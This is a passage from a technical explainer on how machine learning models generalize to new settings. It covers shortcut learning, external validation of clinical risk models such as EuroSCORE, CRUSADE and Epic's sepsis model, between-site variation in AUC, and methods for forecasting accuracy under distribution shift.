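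*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes similar results in medicine. One set of models detected eye disease in photographs of the retina. On images from a type of camera not in the training data, their performance varied more with the random seed than the standard tests suggested. Models for diagnosing skin conditions had stable overall performance from seed to seed, but their performance on particular skin types varied. The standard tests did not cover performance on the new camera or on each skin type, so whether a given model did well there depended on chance rather than on a mistake by the engineers.

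D'Amour and Heller recommend that teams write down the properties a model needs in use and test for them directly. This helps more with conditions a team can list in advance, such as cameras and skin types, than with conditions nobody on the team has thought of.

### Shortcuts that work only at home

Some models that fit the training data rely on cues that have nothing to do with the task, which researchers call shortcut learning. A shortcut can be accurate in one setting because the cue and the right answer happen to occur together there. The hip-fracture model in the first section seems to have relied partly on such cues.

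A model that relies on a shortcut will usually still do well on a held-out test from the same source, because the cue and the answer occur together in the test cases too. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) show this in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, which leave traces largely invisible to people. They assigned one combination to each category, so that every picture of a given kind of dog, for example, might have the same compression. They controlled the strength of the link between compression and category by changing the proportion of pictures that followed this rule.

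As the link between compression and category grew stronger, the models relied more on compression and less on what was in the picture. Their accuracy fell on the original test images, with the largest drops at the strongest links, but rose on test images with the same link. A team that took its test cases from the same source as its training data would have seen only the rising score and concluded that the model was improving.

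The link in this experiment was artificial, but weaker ones occur naturally. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million captioned web images that still carried camera information. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. A model can learn to use such traces to identify the subject, and they will mislead it when people photograph the same subjects with different equipment.

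### Whether large pretrained models still take shortcuts

The underspecification experiments date from 2020, and many teams now build systems differently. Instead of training a model from scratch, they often adapt a foundation model, which another organisation has trained on a very large body of data, to their task. Recent studies suggest that some of these models rely less on accidental cues, as one might hope given how much more training data they have had, but that the problem remains.

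In pathology, for example, hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a recognisable signature in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models. Their internal representations grouped images more strongly by hospital than by biology, so it was easier to identify an image's hospital from them than its cancer type. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the same work, the hospital could be identified with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

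This affected diagnoses. When a classifier built on one of these models mistook one cancer type for another, it did so because the image resembled images of other cancer types from the same hospital. At a hospital where most slides show one kind of cancer, such a classifier could look accurate because it had partly learned to recognise the hospital.

Later work has confirmed that the models differ in robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes an evaluation of 20 pathology models, which scored between 0.463 and 0.877. None was fully robust, and correcting for differences in staining and adjusting the models' representations did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) likewise found no model that was robust throughout, but models whose representations depended more on biology lost less performance to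 shortcuts. A team could therefore measure this dependence to choose a better starting model, though the paper says the measure does not replace external validation.

General-purpose models have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in ordinary images and used them to test large models that answer questions about pictures. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models handle misleading patterns that were not in those examples, but it reduced their overall performance. Some of a model's accuracy may therefore come from the same reliance on misleading patterns that teams want to remove.

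How a developer trains a model also matters. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that models with the same design can differ substantially in how much they rely on parts of the picture outside the object, depending on the training routine. Its measure of that reliance has not been checked against known shortcuts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Stojnić and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 relied less on camera traces when its training included images with altered colours, blurring and conversion to grey. With these changes, its accuracy on a test made of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. A skilled team can therefore reduce the problem, but 30% is still low, and a team that had tested only on photographs would not have known how poorly its model did on sketches.

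### New to the team but not to the model

So far, "untested" has meant untested by the team, but a foundation model may have learned from far more settings than the team has worked in. For example, a company that has driven only in dry towns may use a vision model whose supplier trained it on millions of images of snow, so a snowy street may closely resemble the model's training data.

There is good evidence that broad training data helps results carry over to new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a model pretrained on 300 million images scored far higher on altered images than the fifty smaller models did. Among the 20 pathology models, those with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. In terms of the theory, broad training data can reduce the divergence between the source and the new setting.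 A single model that does well in many settings shows that λ is small across them.

If the supplier has tested the model on snow and published the results, those results can narrow the team's range too. In the earlier case, the untested share was 5% and the failure rate elsewhere was 1%. If the supplier's tests cover four of those five percentage points and also show a 1% failure rate, the untested share falls to 1% and the overall failure rate lies between 0.99% and 1.99%. The customer who required a rate below 2% could now accept the system, even though the team had never operated it in snow. This assumes that the supplier measured the same kind of failure on the same system, and that its snow was like the snow in the new town.

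Training on a condition is weaker evidence that a model can handle it than testing in that condition. A model may have learned from pictures of snow and still handle snow badly, and a team often has no detailed record of what the supplier's data contained. Models can also learn stronger shortcuts from larger datasets. Stojnić and colleagues compared models trained on the standard ImageNet collection with models trained on a larger version with many more categories. The link between image compression and category was slightly stronger in the larger version, and the models trained on it were consistently more sensitive to traces of cameras and image processing. DINO models, which learn from images without category labels or captions, were less sensitive to these traces but still affected by them. The training method and the accidental correlations in the data may matter as much as the number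 of images.

A supplier's test results may also stop holding once a team adapts the model, because the supplier tested it before that change. Most teams adapt a foundation model by training it further on their own data, which usually come from the narrow conditions they already know. D'Amour and Heller and their colleagues repeatedly adapted the model pretrained on 300 million images, changing only the random seed at this final stage. The resulting models again performed similarly on the ordinary test but varied much more on altered images. A team that relies on the supplier's tests for snow should therefore repeat at least some of them on the version it plans to use.

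## How much performance varies from one setting to the next

The theory in the previous section gives an upper limit on how much worse a system can do in a new setting, but it doesn't show how much worse systems usually do. To find out, researchers have to test the same system in many places. This is practical in clinical prediction, because any hospital can apply a published risk model to its own records and compare the predictions with what happened to its patients. For a few models, researchers have done this dozens of times.

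### Heart models in new hospitals

Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, gathered such results for heart disease and stroke. They started from a Tufts Medical Center registry of 1,382 models published between 1990 and March 2015, then searched the articles citing those models for tests of the same model, on the same outcome, in different patients. They found 2,030 of these external validations, but 807 of the models (58%) had none, while one version of EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model from the first section, had 94.

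Because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, Wessler and colleagues measured each change against the part of the original AUC that lay above 0.5:

change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5) × 100%

The median AUC in the original studies was 0.77, which is 0.27 above chance (0.5). Across the validations, the median loss was 11.1% of a model's margin above chance, equivalent to a fall from 0.77 to 0.74. Some of this loss probably has nothing to do with the new hospital, because developers often test a model on the same patients they used to build it, which tends to inflate its original score.

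Individual results varied widely around the median. In a quarter of the validations the model lost at least 32.4%, which would take an AUC of 0.77 down to about 0.68. In another quarter it gained at least 2.7%. Wessler and colleagues say that 19% of validations matched or beat the original AUC, but this seems inconsistent with a quarter of them showing gains. Their counts of 795 results below the original and 352 at or above it give 31%.

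These figures measure only how well a model ranks patients, not whether the risks it predicts are too high, as EuroSCORE's were in Britain. Only 53% of the validations reported a comparison of predicted with actual risk, and 86% of the models in the registry had no such comparison from outside the original study.

### Grading how similar the new patients were

A team that wants to move its system will usually argue that the new setting resembles the old one. Wessler and colleagues tested how much such resemblance is worth. For the ten conditions with the most models, specialists wrote rules for comparing the original patients with the new ones on five points:

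- where the study recruited patients, such as an emergency room or an outpatient clinic
- the main criteria for including or excluding them
- the type of treatment
- the period in which they were treated
- the length of follow-up

Two clinicians then applied the rules to each pair of populations, and the study team settled any disagreements.

| Similarity to the original patients | Validations | Median loss | Middle half of results |
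|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 3.7% | 13.2% loss to 3.1% gain |
| Related | 862 | 9.0% | 27.6% loss to 3.9% gain |
| Distantly related | 717 | 17.2% | 42.3% loss to no change |

The clinicians' grades were clearly informative, since the median loss roughly doubled from each grade to the next. After Wessler and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, including whether the model's own authors had run the validation, the loss was still about 10 percentage points greater in distant populations, though the uncertainty was large (0.8 to 18.8 points).

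The grades were much less useful for predicting the result of a single validation. A quarter of the distantly related validations showed no loss, while a quarter of those in the middle grade lost more than 27.6%. The top grade, for closely related patients, covered only 7% of the graded validations. It also included some tests on patients from the original data, such as those treated in a later period, so its 3.7% figure may understate the loss at a hospital that played no part in development.

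### Separating chance from real differences between settings

The raw spread of results exaggerates how much settings differ, because each validation uses a limited sample. The median validation had 861 patients, of whom 68 had the outcome. By a standard approximation, a study of that size measures an AUC of 0.73 to within about 0.07. Two hospitals where a model works equally well could easily report 0.70 and 0.77.

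To remove this effect, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, analysed 1,603 validations of 469 models from the same registry. They used a model with two levels. At the upper level, each prediction model has an average AUC over all settings, and its true AUC in any one setting differs from that average. The standard deviation of these differences is the between-setting spread, τ. At the lower level, the AUC that a study reports differs from the true AUC in its setting because the study has a limited number of patients. Put together,

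reported AUC = average AUC + difference due to the setting + sampling error

A hospital can shrink the sampling error by including more patients, but this does nothing to the difference due to the setting.

To estimate τ for one model, researchers need results from several settings, but 51% of the 469 models had only one external validation. In that case the usual methods set τ to zero, which treats settings as identical when there is too little evidence to tell. They often do the same with a handful of validations, because chance alone could explain the variation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues instead assumed that τ varies from model to model around a typical value, and they estimated its distribution from all 469 models at once. The mean was 0.055 and the standard deviation 0.015.

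The prediction interval, the range in which the true AUC in one new setting should fall, is then

average AUC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of the estimated average. Each further validation reduces s, and after enough of them it is close to zero. What remains is 1.96 × τ, or about 0.1 if τ is 0.05. So even if hundreds of studies had fixed a model's average AUC at exactly 0.75, its AUC in the next hospital could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. EuroSCORE comes close to this situation. In van Leeuwen and colleagues' analysis of 83 of its validations, the average became steadily more certain while the range for a new hospital stayed wide. Its reported AUCs in the registry run from 0.48 to 0.90.

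Van Leeuwen and colleagues took the first few validations of each model, calculated a 95% prediction interval for the next one, and counted how often the next result fell inside. With only one validation, the usual methods gave intervals that missed far more often than the intended 5%. Setting τ, the standard deviation of a model's true performance across settings, to 0.055 for every model brought the share of results inside the interval close to 95%. A team with one external result can therefore use a τ estimated from other models instead of assuming that it is zero. However, the value of 0.055 comes from heart models published before 2015, and other kinds of system may vary more or less.

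### Nine tests of one bleeding score

CRUSADE is a score for the risk of major bleeding in patients with a type of heart attack. A year after it was developed, a study of Spanish patients found that it had an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. The interval shows only how precisely the study measured the AUC for patients like its own, so a hospital elsewhere could not count on an AUC of at least 0.77.

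The next published validation gave 0.61, and the seven after it gave results from 0.51 to 0.81. When van Leeuwen and colleagues combined all nine, the average was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, which lies entirely below the first study's interval. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50, which is useless, to 0.89, which is very good.

Borrowing τ would have made the forecast much more cautious but would not have prevented the mistake. The first study's standard error was about 0.026. If a hospital had combined that with a τ of 0.055, it would have had √(0.026² + 0.055²), or about 0.061, and a range of roughly 0.70 to 0.94 instead of 0.77 to 0.87. Five of the eight later results still fell below 0.70.

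One reason is that this calculation treats the first setting as typical. The score may have suited the Spanish patients unusually well, so τ should count twice, once for the first setting and once for the next. The range then becomes 0.66 to 0.98, and the top of that range is hardly believable for a heart model. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that the models' average AUCs centre on 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a first result of 0.82 is more likely to be above the model's own average than below it. Taking this into account lowers the range to about 0.64 to 0.92.

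Three of the eight later results were below even that. CRUSADE seems to vary more than most models. Its estimated τ is 0.09, and by van Leeuwen and colleagues' figures, about 95% of models have a τ between 0.03 and 0.09. They also picked CRUSADE as an illustration, so it is probably more striking than average. But a team that has seen only its first good result cannot tell whether its own system's performance varies as much.

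### Why settings are the sample

The number of settings in a test can matter much more than the number of cases, the figure teams often use to describe their evidence. Patients at the same hospital share its equipment, staff and practices, so their results tend to be similar, as do a vehicle's results over successive miles driven into low sun. A test on 10,000 patients can therefore be weaker evidence of how a system will perform elsewhere than a test on 861 patients from more hospitals.

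Statisticians measure this with the within-site correlation ρ, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between sites. If N cases come from sites with m cases each, they carry as much information about the average over all sites as this number of independent cases:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a team has 1,000 cases from each of 10 hospitals, and ρ, the correlation between errors on cases from the same hospital, is 0.05. The 10,000 cases then give only as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 196, independent cases. If the system's error rate is 10%, the team can estimate the average across hospitals to within about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 independent cases, the margin would be 0.6 points.

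Collecting more cases at the same 10 hospitals barely helps. With 2,000 from each, the total is equivalent to 198 independent cases, and the limit is 200 (10 hospitals divided by a within-hospital correlation of 0.05). Collecting 500 cases from each of 20 hospitals, 10,000 in total, gives the equivalent of about 385. A team that has tested in only one hospital has the equivalent of at most 20 independent cases, however many patients it includes.

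Even a correlation of 0.05 can have such an effect, because it implies large differences between hospitals. If the overall error rate is 10%, the error rates of individual hospitals have a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points. An error rate of 3% at one hospital and 17% at another would both be unremarkable.

### Patient mix and model failure

A fall in AUC does not always mean the model has become wrong. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of some outcome and half have a 50% risk, and a model gives every patient the correct figure. Its AUC is 0.74. At a second hospital the two halves have risks of 20% and 40%, and the model is again right about everyone. Its AUC is only 0.62, because patients whose risks are closer together are harder to rank. If all the patients had the same risk, even a model that gave the correct risk would score 0.5.

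AUC can rise for similar reasons. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* (2017) shows that a model's AUC can differ between two populations even when each risk factor has the same effect in both, because the factors occur together more often in one than in the other. A model with a low AUC in its original population may therefore have a higher one in another.

To separate patient mix from model failure, researchers calculate the AUC that a model would have in the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. The difference between the original AUC and this figure is due to patient mix, and any further fall is due to the model. The calculation needs each patient's data, which published validations rarely provide. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) used such data from clinical trials to run 158 validations of 104 heart models in *Generalizability of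 Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. Van Leeuwen and colleagues report that the typical AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and that the narrower range of patients in the trials explained about half of the fall. Patient mix alone would therefore have lowered the AUC to roughly 0.70, and the models' own errors lowered it further to 0.64.

Clinical trials select their patients, so they contain a narrower range than an ordinary hospital does. Patient mix therefore probably explains less than half of the fall when a model moves between two ordinary hospitals. The half that patient mix did not explain also mattered in practice. *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* looked at treatment thresholds from half to twice the average risk. For 91% of the models, using the model could be worse at one or more of these thresholds than a simple default policy, such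 as treating everyone or no one. Adjusting a model to the new patients made this much less likely.

### The Epic sepsis model

Most models in the Tufts registry are simple scores from academic studies. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to a large share of American hospitals, released a commercial model in 2018. It warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. By the reasoning above, the number of health systems those encounters came from mattered more than the number of encounters.

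*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

The gap came partly from the new hospital and partly from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that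 the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic's definition was a poor fit for a hospital that wants early warnings, because a model that recognises sepsis only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics gives the doctor no new information.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the sepsis model's first version. Those tests did not all use the same method. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition of sepsis at four American health systems, and the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences between settings could therefore change the AUC by nearly 0.2 even when the definition of sepsis stayed the same.

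By then Epic had replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) dates the second version to November 2022 and describes it as a different type of model that uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on local data. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version at three sites. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters.

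| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and at two of the four it scored above the top of Epic's own range. This time the average was fairly close to the developer's figures, but the sites still differed. The standard deviation of the four AUCs is about 0.046, close to the typical τ for heart models. Very little of that spread can be due to chance, because each site had more than 30,000 encounters. The spread remained even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients before using it.

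Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis present on admission than the more complex sepsis that develops in hospital. That would explain its lower performance at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large referral centres with sicker patients. The cut-off scores hospitals would use for alerts varied more than the AUC did. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught well under 60% with Emory's cut-off of 37.

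The study may overstate the second version's performance for two reasons. Staff could see its alerts, which might have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The researchers also excluded patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores that early. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Epic said that, as of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 health care organisations still had the first.

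### Recent results for medical AI

Several newer systems have kept their performance in new hospitals. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) reviews AI for reading electrocardiograms, the electrical traces of the heartbeat, and describes a model that detects when the heart is pumping weakly. The model reached an AUC of 0.92 across four American health systems with machines from different manufacturers. A model for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 in external tests. A third model, for heart attacks, fell from 0.91 to 0.85 in German patients, but it could still be useful because it did much better than clinicians, who scored 0.65.

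Across 40 externally validated studies of AI in cardiology, which Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz also cite, the AUC fell by an average of only about 2 percentage points between internal and external tests. That fall is similar to the median in the Tufts registry, which would be 3 points for a model with an initial AUC of 0.77. The average does not show how widely individual results varied.

Such averages cover only systems that someone has tested elsewhere, which are rare in some fields. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 of the studies (7.6%) had tested a model on data from a different source. Ten cases allowed a comparison of internal and external results within one study, and the external result was worse in eight. The review favoured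 frequently cited papers, so it may not represent the whole field.

Reviews that find performance doesn't fall in external tests often rely on few such tests. In *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), models that predict the return of a severe facial pain after surgery had an average AUC of 0.83 in external tests and 0.81 in internal ones, but the external average came from only two studies. By contrast, *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (2026) covered 15 external groups of patients, in which the models' AUCs ranged from about 0.57 to 0.90 and averaged 0.72. Some of that range reflects differences between the models as well as between the settings.

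Cancer imaging offers a clear recent example of average performance holding steady while individual results vary widely. After chemotherapy or radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, some patients have no living tumour left and might avoid surgery if doctors could identify them. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined 27 internal and 16 external tests of models designed to identify such patients from scans. The average AUC was 0.86 in the internal tests and 0.84 in the external ones.

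Li and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which they would expect the results of a similar new study to fall. For sensitivity, the share of tumour-free patients whom a model correctly identifies, the interval was 57% to 89% in internal tests and 34% to 93% in external ones. For specificity, the share of patients with remaining tumour whom it correctly identifies, the interval was 60% to 93% in internal tests and 36% to 98% in external ones. These limits are rough, because all but one of the 33 studies came from China and Li and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Specificity matters a great deal here, because a patient wrongly declared free of tumour might go without a needed operation. On these figures, a hospital adopting such a model could find that it misses remaining tumour in anywhere from 2% to 64% of the patients who have it.

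## Forecasting performance where no results exist yet

To calculate a prediction interval for a new hospital, a team needs results from other hospitals, or at least an estimate, borrowed from similar models, of how much performance varies between settings. A team moving its system for the first time may have neither. It has its old test results and perhaps some inputs from the new setting that lack correct answers, such as X-rays that no radiologist has read. Researchers have developed methods for forecasting accuracy from this material, and several work well on standard test sets. Each method assumes something about how the new setting differs from the old one, and the team usually cannot check that assumption without correct answers.

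### Accuracy on the line

There is good evidence that a model's results in tested conditions can predict its results in new ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on the same examples, plotting each model's score on held-out cases from the same source against its score on cases from different conditions. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. For many changes in conditions, the points fell almost exactly on a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

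| Training data | New conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | A new test set built to match the original | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new test set built to match the original | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
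| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

The line is straight only on a scale that stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve to its left, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. The line is then

z(new accuracy) = a × z(old accuracy) + b

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source generally moved it along the line, so a team that raised its model's accuracy in the conditions it had tested could expect higher accuracy in the new conditions too. The line also gives a much more precise estimate than Ben-David and colleagues' formula, which only sets an upper limit on the error.

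Miller and colleagues derived such a line for a simple artificial task with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The new conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and shift the clouds in a random direction. For a simple classifier, a is α/γ and b is close to zero. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%. The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the models, since a random shift in so many dimensions hardly affects any one model. If the new conditions instead change the features that the models rely on, their accuracies can depart from the line.

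### Ranking models and predicting the drop

Where the line holds, a team choosing between two models can pick the one that scores higher on the original test. To predict how far that score will fall, the team also needs the line's coefficients, a and b, which differ from one change of conditions to the next. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the lines for two test sets that researchers built to reproduce CIFAR-10. By those lines, a model that scores 95% on the original test would score about 88% on one reproduction and 84% on the other. The team could not tell from the original results which drop to expect.

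A team can find a and b by scoring some models in the new conditions. Two models with different accuracies are enough to fit a rough line, which the team can then use to forecast any other model's new score from its old one. But scoring those first models requires correct answers from the new conditions, so the forecast depends on some new results.

Even a very high R² can hide differences that matter to a team. The plots include both weak and strong models, and over such a wide range a line can fit well even if models with almost equal scores on the ordinary test differ by several points under other conditions. The fifty image classifiers in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment were nearly tied on the ordinary test, but on pixelated images the best and worst typically differed by about 11 points.

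Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* describes interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who had used benchmarks (standard tests of models) or decided against them. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, but those working on products and policy often thought them inadequate for substantive decisions, even when their own organisation had built the test for a specific task.

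Recent work suggests that performance on familiar data is a useful guide to performance on unfamiliar data for language models too. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how well models would handle computer code from outside their usual test data. One used their loss on familiar text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and the other used measures of the models' internal structure. One of the structural measures had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss on code, but the loss on familiar text was still the better predictor.

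### When better scores at home mean worse scores elsewhere

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments came when models trained to detect tumours in breast tissue were tested on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, a change that many medical teams face. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

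It is hard to tell in advance which changes to the data will break the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the changed data. When Miller and colleagues tested artificial fog on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear fit had an R² of 0.990, but with simple random noise R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

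Models that are more accurate on data like their training data can even be less accurate on new kinds of data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, coloured pictures of handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, and then made some of the training labels wrong. They trained models until these reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on pictures with a weaker link between colour and label. Models that did better on pictures like the training ones also did better on the new pictures when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were.

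Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had linked the type of object to the region. They added heavy label noise for some models, and the relationship between accuracy in the original conditions and accuracy in new ones reversed only among the models that reproduced every wrong label. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to rely on irrelevant details of the image, which may change in new conditions. In a simulation with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy in the original conditions and lowered it in the new ones.

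These experiments used artificial links and far more label noise than most teams would knowingly accept. The reversal also disappeared when the models did not fully memorise the satellite labels, although the relationship was weaker than with clean labels. A team can therefore reduce this risk by checking its labels and stopping training earlier.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, raise a broader objection. A model that uses a shortcut gains accuracy on data like its training data and loses accuracy wherever the shortcut misleads. If a test set exposes this, there should not be a strong positive correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the test set, but most widely used test sets show one. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that those test sets lack the harmful changes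 they are supposed to contain.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. It could score well on patients already being treated and miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

An overall line can hide groups of similar cases that do not follow it, so the lines alone do not show that harmful changes are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the benchmarks for such groups. They found some, at times making up more than half of the new test set, in which models that were more accurate on the original test data were less accurate on the new cases. A new customer's cases may come mostly from such a group.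 Because the researchers searched for these groups, their result does not show how often a team will meet one.

Classifiers built on language models can also lose most of their apparent advantage on new data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to grade language learners' writing from the internal states of language models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct grades, the probes averaged 0.587 on writing from the collections used in training and 0.379 on writing from other collections. Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, apparently because they had learned to recognise a text's language and topic as well as its quality.

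### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A team with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can run its model on them and use the outputs to forecast its accuracy. Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest forecast uses the average confidence on the new cases as the predicted accuracy, which works only if the model's confidence is right on average.

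Average thresholded confidence, a method introduced by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, avoids part of this problem. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled cases from the old setting.
2. Find the confidence level below which the same share of those old cases falls.
3. Count the share of new cases below that level and take it as the predicted error rate.

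Suppose a model gets 8% of its old cases wrong, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 8% of all the old cases. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 21% of the new cases, the method predicts 79% accuracy. The method uses 0.7 only as a dividing line, so it does not have to mean a 70% chance of being right. The old cases below the line also do not have to be the ones the model got wrong, as long as the two shares match.

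Garg and colleagues compared the forecasts with the true accuracy on many datasets. The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points, after they adjusted the models' confidence on the old data.

| New conditions | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Online comments | 7.1 | 11.0 |
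| 17 categories of living things, familiar kinds | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| The same 17 categories, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| 26 categories of objects, familiar kinds | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| The same 26 categories, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The thresholded forecasts were better in every row, but they were poor when a category contained kinds of thing missing from the training data, such as new breeds of dog. A team most needs a forecast in this situation, because it has no similar cases of its own. With an average error of 18 points, a predicted accuracy of 79% is almost useless, and individual forecasts can be off by more.

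Garg and colleagues proved that the method works in a simple case where a model uses one reliable cue and one shortcut, and only the strength of the shortcut changes. If the reliable cue changes too, the forecast can be wrong. For example, it will be too optimistic if the strongest values of that cue no longer occur.

Another approach is to train a second model to make the forecast. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains one to estimate performance from a summary of how the original model's training data differ from the new inputs. Such a forecaster may fail when the new change is unlike the ones it learned from. Garg and colleagues saw this with a simpler forecaster, which they fitted to changes involving familiar kinds of living things and then applied to new kinds. Fitting reduced its average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but thresholded confidence had an average error of 10.2 without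 any fitting.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Baek and colleagues' method uses several models instead of one. Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, so a team can measure agreement without knowing which answer is right. Baek and colleagues compared pairs of neural networks and found that, where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A team can therefore estimate a and b from agreement alone:

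1. Train several neural networks on the old data.
2. For each pair, measure how often they agree on old cases and on new ones.
3. Convert these shares to the z scale, plot new against old, and check that the points lie on a line.
4. Fit the line and apply it to the model's measured accuracy on old cases.

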